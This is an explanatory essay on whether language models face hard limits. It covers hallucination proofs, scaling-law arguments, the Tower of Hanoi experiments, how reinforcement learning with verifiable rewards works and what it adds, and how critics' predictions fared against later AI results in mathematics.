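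Failing on infinitely many questions may not matter in practice. There are infinitely many questions more than a trillion words long, and no user will ever ask one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of Xu's theorem, then argues that enough good training data can make such failures arbitrarily rare.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model that always answers will get certain facts wrong. These facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai's team rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline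 to answer. They put much of the blame on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", since a guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring.

A different kind of ceiling comes from missing information. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

*H(Y)* measures the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the request, and *I(X;Y)* measures how much of that uncertainty the request removes. Suppose half of a firm's clients want dates written with the day first, and a request for an invoice doesn't include the client's preferred format. Neither a human clerk nor a model of any size can get more than half of the dates right.

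For formal proofs and fully specified programs, the ceiling is 1, so perfection is possible. A saved note about the client raises the ceiling for the invoice to 1 as well. Only matters of taste, where no fact settles the right answer, leave a permanent gap. Majumdar finds some support for this in benchmark scores. On maths tests where the leading models' scores have bunched together, the best scores are nearly perfect, but on most writing tests the scores have bunched together well below the maximum.

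This theorem supports Sutton's argument better than the hallucination proofs do. An assistant that remembers its clients has a higher ceiling than one that starts each day with no memory of them. But the theorem holds whether the memory is in the weights or in a file.

### The wall in the scaling laws

Coveney and Succi start from the power law that Kaplan's team measured in 2020:

$$L = \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

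Here *N* is the amount of resources that went into a model, and *N_c* is a constant. To divide the loss by ten, a developer must multiply *N* by 10 to the power 1/α. Coveney and Succi take 0.1 as a generous value for α, which makes the multiple ten billion. Kaplan's exponent for computation was only 0.05, which raises the multiple to 10²⁰. Random sampling, which physicists often use to estimate quantities and regard as slow, needs only a hundred times the work to make the error ten times smaller.

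The arithmetic is correct, but it implies a limit on reliability only if loss measures unreliability, and Coveney and Succi admit that it is an imperfect measure. Most of a large language model's loss may reflect the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. By Hoffmann's formula, cutting the rest of Chinchilla's loss tenfold would take about five million times the computation. That increase is still far too expensive, but it is trillions of times smaller than 10²⁰.

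Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that such a floor makes matters worse, because total loss then falls even more slowly as models grow. Total loss does fall more slowly, but the slowdown comes from counting the unpredictability of text as the model's error.

They also borrow an explanation of why the exponents are so small. Picture the data as filling a space with *d* dimensions, which a network divides into *N* small cells, fitting a flat surface inside each. The sides of the cells have length *N* to the power −1/*d*. The gap between a smooth curve and a flat surface grows with the square of that length, and the loss squares the gap again, so

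$$L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

With 40 dimensions, the exponent is 0.1. Succi and colleagues estimate around 100 dimensions for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and they expect rough, irregular data to lower the exponent further.

This plausibly explains why scaling is slow when a developer changes nothing else, but developers do change other things. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. In their original paper, Coveney and Succi concede that the exponents are still positive, so scaling is "wall-free, for now". They also describe a way forward, in which a language model proposes ideas and other components test them. Their wall is therefore a forecast about the resources one method will need.

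### The Illusion of Thinking

People often cite an experiment by Apple researchers as if it were a proof. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need at least 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river with limits on who could be left together.

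The researchers compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary versions of the same models. They gave each model 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help.

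*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) correctly pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had tested such cases and counted them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the puzzle with only solvable versions, and the models solved it with more than a hundred pairs. But the unsolvable cases don't explain all the failures, because the models Apple tested also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 moves.

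The *Comment* also objected that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much text a model could output. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 15-disk solution takes about 330,000 tokens, five times the models' output limit. When critics asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote it. But the limit does not explain failures on smaller puzzles. An eight-disk solution needs only 255 moves and would fit easily, yet *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. Alex Lawsen, who wrote the *Comment* with Claude, later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

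That November, a system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making over a million moves without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a fresh call to a small language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The system repeated each call until one answer was ahead by *k* votes. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

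$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With *p* at 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing all million moves without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. LeCun argues that independent errors add up until they ruin the answer, but the voting here relies on that same independence to cancel them out.

The models in this system didn't have to plan, because people had already divided the job into steps. The system does refute the idea that a small error rate must make any long task fail. Apple's results fairly described how several models behaved in early 2025, but their collapse couldn't show that later models would fail too. An AI that solves a Millennium Prize problem, for instance, has to keep a long argument correct from beginning to end.

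### From a network to a system

Many of these results describe a fixed network that receives one input and gives one answer. Companies now put the network inside a loop that can save notes, look things up, run programs and try again.

Repeated attempts can make up for a lot of unreliability. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. The system then needs a way to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a proof or a puzzle and hard for a letter to an easily offended client. Without a checker, it can only take a vote, which makes it less reliable if the most common answer is wrong.

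In a conversation with Fridman, LeCun accepted that a model can reason in a simple way by generating many answers and selecting the best, but he called this kind of search "incredibly wasteful". He would rather have a system improve an abstract plan of its answer before putting anything into words. He may be right, but a wasteful method can still find a good answer, and computation keeps getting cheaper.

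Notes outside the context remove the limit on how much working a model can store, so in principle the whole loop can compute anything a computer can. The model can also hand long stretches of exact work to programs, as *The Deterministic Horizon* recommends. Still, no system can solve problems that no program can solve, or supply information it hasn't been given and has no way to find. These two limits apply to Sutton's agents as much as to language models.

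A separate question is whether a language model will learn to use its notes, tools and extra attempts well. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2023 that reinforcement learning might be one way for a model to learn this.

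## Does reinforcement learning take language models past the limits of imitation?

Companies now train language models to make good use of their written reasoning steps mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests, and the result of the check is the reward. This addresses part of Sutton's complaint about imitation. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it had.

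### Eight attempts at one problem

Developers start with a pretrained model that can already solve some of the problems, then repeat three steps:

1. They give the model a problem and have it write several answers, each with its full working.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the successful answers become likelier and the failed ones less likely.

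The algorithm needs to know how much better or worse each answer was than the model's usual standard. GRPO, a popular method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, finds this out by comparing the answers with one another. It gives answer *i* an *advantage* of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where *rᵢ* is the answer's reward, *r̄* is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation.

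Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to that answer's advantage. It doesn't separate the steps that mattered from those that didn't, so a pointless detour in a right answer also becomes more likely. Over thousands of problems, useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and the effects on detours tend to cancel out.

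If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain no success.

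Developers usually limit how far one batch of answers can change the weights, and compensate for the small steps by training on many answers. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 rounds of training, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem. This modest academic experiment used about 1.6 million answers in total.

### From o1 to most of the computing budget

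OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, with two graphs showing that its accuracy on a maths competition rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. Interconnects' *crafting a good reasoning model* relays analyst Dylan Patel's view that o1 was the same pretrained model as GPT-4o with different later training. The losses OpenAI published two years later are identical for the two models, which fits this view. The name RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 paper of November 2024, which Lambert helped write.

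DeepSeek made the method public in January 2025. It first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, without showing it any worked examples. In DeepSeek's tests, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company fine-tuned a model on examples of reasoning, trained it on rewards, fine-tuned it on a selection of its own best answers, and then trained it on rewards again.

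Researchers had tried reinforcement learning on language models for years before this. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* suggests that it began to work partly because pretrained models only became good enough from about 2024. That supports Dwarkesh Patel's argument against Sutton that a network has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from reward. The lecture also credits more stable training methods and the clean signal from maths and code.

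Reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining have since taken a much larger share of AI companies' computation. In a talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computation. Between early 2024 and the end of 2026, the share for this later training rises from 5% to 55%, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, though the last few quarters are forecasts. Total computation also grew enormously, so the amount used for pretraining may not have fallen.

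Much of this computation goes into writing the answers. In one day of a Microsoft AI training run, the median attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes. The median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes, during which the model acted and saw the result 249 times. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes Beam, a model that the company Reflection pretrained on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks. Reflection then spent another four weeks on reinforcement learning, with 10,500 chips and more than 100 million attempts. Reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining.

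### Solving a problem once in 256 tries

In 2025 a team at Tsinghua University questioned whether all this practice teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of its *k* answers is right. If it solves the problem with probability *p* on each try, it passes with probability

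$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail a test that allows one try. With 256 tries, its probability of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. So pass@256 roughly indicates which problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them.

The trained models solved more problems than the untrained ones when each had only a few tries. As the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them on every maths benchmark in the study. With 128 tries, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems on one of these benchmarks before RLVR than after it.

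A made-up test with two problems shows how training can raise one score while lowering the other:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average with one try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the model's ordinary score. But the model now uses the approach that solves A so often that it no longer uses the one that occasionally solved B.

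Because a wrong argument can lead to the right number, Yue and colleagues read the base models' working on the hardest maths problems to check whether they had just guessed. On one benchmark, the base model had solved 25 of these problems and had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Coding problems gave similar results, and passing a full set of code tests by luck is nearly impossible. The researchers concluded that a model's reasoning ability after RLVR comes from the base model and doesn't exceed it.

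They also found that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve. This counts against Sutton's view, because here imitation added new abilities while reward only made existing ones reliable. The result doesn't settle much on its own, though, because it doesn't explain where the stronger model's abilities came from.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue's side by looking more closely at one small model. After RLVR, the model could solve 29 school maths problems that it had previously got wrong. The original model also solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Much of what the model learned from a short period of training was how to lay out an answer, though longer training did modestly improve its reasoning.

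### The case that RLVR adds abilities

Pass@256 may be an unfair test of what a model has gained. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model that gets even one of eight answers to a problem right in training probably has a success rate high enough to make success in 256 tries almost certain. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of answers the model gives. In their experiment, the last three-quarters of training raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved, which hid the gain. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's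 score on difficult benchmarks. This method needs a separate penalty for wrong answers, because GRPO's formula gives every answer an advantage of zero when all eight are wrong.

Others think the early studies stopped training too soon. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 rounds, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as maths and code. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises their study, ProRL, as arguing that prolonged training can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

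*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers controlled everything their models saw in pretraining, which is impossible with a commercial model. They found that reinforcement learning increased what a model could solve in 128 tries only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Yue's team had tested maths and code, which pretraining covers heavily, so there may have been little room for improvement.

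The most detailed recent evidence fits this pattern. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model on maths problems. With 1,024 tries, its score fell on most maths tests. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the model had rarely solved before, its score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The same training therefore reduced the range of problems the model could solve in maths but expanded it on BoxNet.

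They also sorted the model's answers by strategy, comparing 16 answers from before training with 16 from after it for each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the earlier answers. One programming question was to find places where two patterns occur close together. All 16 of the original answers compared every pair of occurrences, while 11 of the later ones used a much faster binary search.

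A strategy missing from 16 answers isn't necessarily new, however. If the original model used it 5% of the time, there would still be a 44% chance that none of the 16 answers showed it. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, changing only how often a network chooses each strategy can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a given number of tries. RLVR could therefore have produced their experimental results without inventing any new strategies.

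Cai and colleagues worked around the problem of all-wrong groups by adding a little imitation. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 tries, showed it a stronger model's reasoning on 20 of them, and then continued with RLVR. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result suggests that RLVR can build on a new idea once the model has it, but may struggle to produce the first example.

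### When reliability becomes an ability

Part of this dispute is about when a model counts as unable to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of tries, even random tokens would produce a right answer. Their test can therefore show only that a model is unlikely to solve a problem within a given number of tries, not that it is unable to.

On long jobs, the distinction between ability and reliability matters much less. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of finishing the job even once in 256 tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99.9%, it will usually finish on the first try. For practical purposes, the trained model can do something new, even though it could already do each step before training.

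This may be why RLVR looks more creative in agents, which take many steps. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained for three rounds to search for information did better with two tries than the original model did with sixteen. But in Yue's experiments, the base models often needed far more than sixteen tries to catch up.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) argues that the debate has overlooked the ability to combine known skills in new ways. It studies this ability with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number by doing arithmetic with a few given numbers. The operations are familiar, and the difficulty lies in combining them. Much human invention also combines familiar parts, and few people would dismiss a new proof because each step was already known.

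Nearly all the public experiments used small models and short training runs. They give good reason to think that RLVR often sharpens abilities the model gained in pretraining, but they can't show that this is all it does when a model trains on a hundred million attempts.

### How far does more practice help?

Pretraining loss follows a smooth curve that lets developers forecast the result of a large run. Khatri and colleagues looked for something similar in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents it, their formula for the success rate after an amount of computation *C* is

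$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R₀* is the initial success rate, and *A* is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and *B* determines how steeply the success rate rises.

For example, a model might start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, with *B* at 1 and the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours. It would reach 40% after 10,000 hours and about 56% after 100,000. Increasing that to a million hours would add less than four points. Khatri's team used the early part of a 100,000-hour run to predict the rest, and the prediction closely matched the result.

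The curve's ceiling, *A*, is specific to a particular model, training method and set of tasks, so it doesn't by itself confirm the limit that critics have been predicting. A much larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation and then surpassed it. Developers who get close to the ceiling can therefore raise it with a better pretrained model, so gains from pretraining and reward can build on each other.

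The forecasts are also less dependable than those for pretraining. Cheng and colleagues found that such curves predicted later performance better for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert still counts scaling laws for reinforcement learning among the field's badly underexplored questions (Lambert, 2026).

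Toby Ord's more basic worry is that a reward carries very little information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that each token of text gives a model up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which provides at most one bit. On long agent tasks it may write a million tokens first, so it gets around a millionth as much information per token as in pretraining.

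Each check provides at most one bit of information, and less when the result is easier to predict. If a model succeeds half the time, each check provides the full bit. If it succeeds two times in eight, each check provides about 0.8 bits, and at a success rate of 2%, only 0.14.

Ord admits that his argument may be much weaker than it first appears, because some bits of information matter more than others. Whether a proof works, for example, matters far more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He guesses that reward training therefore makes models very good at the tasks companies choose, without the broad side benefits of pretraining. The game-playing agents that DeepMind had to train separately for each game fit that description.

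The evidence is mixed on whether training on one kind of task makes a model better at others. In Cheng's experiments, training on maths always improved maths, but on many other tasks the same problems made one of the two models better and the other worse. Adding coding problems helped with code but not with every other kind of task. These results give little support to the hope that enough maths practice will make a model good at everything, though companies train their models on a far wider range of tasks.

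### Why it worked better than expected

In late 2025 many researchers shared Ord's doubts. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics* reported growing scepticism about whether reinforcement learning could bring AI to the level of human experts. By September 2026 the question had changed to why reinforcement learning was working so well. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) put this question to John Schulman (a co-founder of OpenAI, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines), Beren Millidge (Zyphra) and Charlie O'Neill (Baseten). 张's account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, gives their explanations.

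Millidge gave much of the credit to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model reads a large amount of synthetic reasoning. He thought it took a model about 80% of the way to its final performance, so reinforcement learning only had to refine a model that already reasoned fairly well.

If he is right, that strengthens the case that reward mostly sharpens existing abilities, but also makes it harder to test. Lambert says it is unclear whether a "true base model", with little ability to reason step by step, still exists. The starting model in a comparison before and after RLVR may already have been trained on a great deal of reasoning, some of which may come from earlier models that learned it through reward. DeepSeek did something like this when it used R1-Zero to help start R1's training.

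Millidge's other explanation reverses Ord's argument. A model that learns by imitating worked answers has to match every token, including arbitrary choices of wording, which obscure the few choices that matter. A reward carries only one bit, but that bit is the information the developer cares about. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because the developer still has to generate all the tokens needed to get that bit.

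O'Neill compared learning on individual tasks to a phase transition, like water freezing. A model might succeed on 0.5% of attempts for a long time and then quickly reach 90%. Because tasks improve abruptly at different times, the average across dozens of them rises smoothly. GRPO would encourage such jumps, since a rare success gets a large advantage and makes further successes more likely. By the measure Yue's team used, even this improvement would mostly count as an ability the model already had, because a model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

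Schulman pointed out that reinforcement learning has a drawback in story writing, where models trained with it keep returning to the same themes and character names. This looks like the same narrowing Yue's team measured in maths. One good method may be enough in maths, but a reader who asks for ten stories will want them to differ.

These explanations come from practitioners rather than from controlled experiments, and they could all be partly true. Schulman said that the most important advances had come from kinds of generalisation nobody had good reason to expect, including from easily checked tasks to ones that are harder to check. His view is more optimistic than the academic studies of transfer, though he has seen larger training runs than most academics.

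### A task that a model can repeat a thousand times

Patel discussed the limits of this approach in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He was puzzled that models had become so good at programming while improving much more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications. Success is easy to check in both areas. With an online purchase, for example, one can check whether the right item arrived.

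He answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times in parallel from exactly the same starting point. A developer can make a thousand copies of a software project with a missing feature and set a thousand agents to work on it, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Models need this repetition because they learn little from each attempt. Karpathy had made much the same point in November 2025, when he wrote that a practice environment must be resettable, efficient and rewardable (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025).

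The difference between programming and computer use is decent evidence for this, but it could have other causes. Patel himself mentions that pretraining includes much less good visual material than text, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. Either could slow progress on computer use even if practice were unlimited.

If his explanation is right, computer use should improve quickly once developers have realistic copies of websites for models to practise on. Companies seem to believe this. Start-ups were already building replicas of Amazon and Gmail in 2025, according to a report by Metz listed in the *‘RL scaling’ directory* on gwern.net. Patel expects computer use to be solved fairly soon, partly because models will be able to build the replicas themselves. In September, O'Neill still expected it to take about a year to develop an AI that could do a remote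 office worker's job through programming interfaces, and two years if the AI had to use a browser.

Patel's argument is stronger where nobody can build a replica. Winning a court case or starting a company may take years, and a lawyer can't rerun the same trial with a different opening statement. The invoice assistant would have the same problem. Its developer could generate a million fictional invoices for it to fill in, but could not find out how one touchy client would have reacted to a thousand different reminders. Developers increasingly use other language models to grade work that no simple program can check, but a model's grade for a reminder still wouldn't show how the client would have reacted.

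Companies are betting that a model which has practised on enough repeatable tasks will also handle tasks that aren't repeatable. Patel doubts this. He cites Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they serve users with longer contexts than they trained on, and infers that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since it was about a technical mismatch in text length. Millidge told him in September that "we do actually see this kind of generalization" from reinforcement learning. How far it extends remains unclear, and Patel's examples of politics and business are the hardest cases to test.

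### Reward, but only before release

Patel's remedy is to let models learn from the work they do for users. He suggests that after a long session, the developer could train a copy of the model, without the session in its context, to make the same predictions as the original, which still has it. The copy's weights would then hold the lessons of the session. This method gives feedback on every token and needs no automatic check, but it can pass on only what the original learned from its context. More speculatively, he proposes that a model could build a simulation of a user's work and practise in it, which would make a one-off task repeatable.

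Those ideas would bring language models closer to what Sutton wants than RLVR does. RLVR is based on reward, but people choose the tasks and write the checks that score them, and each attempt starts afresh. GRPO lacks the value function that temporal-difference learning uses to predict success partway through an attempt, so it assigns credit only after the final check and gives every token the same amount. The usual method also doesn't train the model to predict how the world will respond to its actions, which is how Sutton expects an agent to learn most of what it knows.

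The practice also ends before the customers arrive, so the office worker's corrections still don't change the weights.

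## What have scaled models done since the limits were claimed?

Critics of language models have made public predictions since at least 2022, and enough time has passed to check many of them. The exact wording matters because later events may prove someone right who said that progress was slowing, but prove someone wrong who said that a model would never do a particular thing.

### Predictions from 2022

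In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because he believed this was too obvious for any text to explain. Within about a year, chatbots were getting it right. People had discussed his example online by then, which may have helped, but models can now handle many variations on it. LeCun's prediction was wrong, but his broader claim that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence is still open.

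That March, Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Altman responded by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Three years later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) picked out two paragraphs of the article as central. In one, he had argued that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as deep comprehension. In the other, he had warned that these laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's Law arguably did for computer chips.

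Neither paragraph names a task or a date, so it is hard to tell whether either was right. The title looked wrong at first, because GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessor. But OpenAI's pretraining loss then barely changed for almost three years, so the warning has held up better.

Marcus was more specific that May, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet about what AI would still be unable to do in 2029. His five tasks were following a film, reliably answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. It is too early to settle, but his prediction about proofs already looks shaky, while the one about cooking looks safer. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra converted a new and very difficult proof in 17 hours,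 though the task requires being able to convert any published proof.

### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

When reports of disappointing training runs appeared in November 2024, Marcus wrote that they confirmed his view that language models had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI's own figures later showed that he was largely right about the company's pretraining.

The following February he predicted that the extra reasoning time used by reasoning models would help with maths and code, where companies can generate plenty of verified data, but probably not with the complexities of the open-ended world. He expected hallucinations to continue and general intelligence to remain unlikely in the near term. Much of this has held up. Models still make things up, and the most dramatic progress has come in maths and code. Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025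 was much less accurate.

Marcus underestimated how much models could achieve in the areas he had conceded. That February, he included among his evidence against them the serious hallucinations that the mathematician Daniel Litt had just exposed in OpenAI's research tool. By September 2026, Litt (2026) was writing in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions", three years after they couldn't reliably add two numbers.

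One correct report of failure went out of date within months. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark the full proofs. One model earned about a quarter of the marks, and the rest earned less than 5%. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These problems require proofs several pages long, and Scientific American described them as a kind that AI systems had "failed at spectacularly" until that year.

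GPT-5 came out the next month. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and many users agreed. He also argued that models still broke down on problems unlike those in their training. This criticism was more serious, and unsolved problems in mathematics test it well because no training text contains the answers.

### From test problems to open problems

In February 2026 OpenAI tested a model on First Proof, a set of ten questions that mathematicians had taken from their own research without publishing the answers. OpenAI's *First proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five of the model's answers were probably correct. The company had also thought the model's answer to the second problem was right, until experts persuaded it otherwise.

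In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that a carefully spaced grid was essentially the best arrangement. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, most experts agreed with him, and the model was a language model trained for general reasoning rather than a specialised maths system.

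OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. No one had made progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade, and OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, pointed out that the company hadn't mentioned how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, so its success rate could be ten in eleven or ten in a thousand.

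OpenAI's next large release, on October 6, contained 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they were organised into 372 groups and came from about 4,000 problems. If each group covers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

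A 9% success rate is remarkable in mathematics, though it would be terrible for an invoice assistant, because a failed attempt uses only computation and one correct proof is enough. However, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI also released versions of some proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

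### Navier–Stokes

The largest recorded effort was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the equations make its speed grow without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so a singularity would mean that the equations no longer describe the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner, and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

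OpenAI began the effort on September 1, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It gave groups of AI agents different versions of each open problem, asking some groups to prove a statement and others to disprove it. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this solution, and periodically passed the most useful ideas between groups.

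A group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof 88 hours after the start. Work on Navier–Stokes alone used about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI had found up to then.

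The people involved contributed strategy, and the rumour may have helped by suggesting that a solution was within reach. A dispute over credit also raised questions about training data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions and didn't get an answer. OpenAI later said that nobody had looked at their work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped to improve its models.

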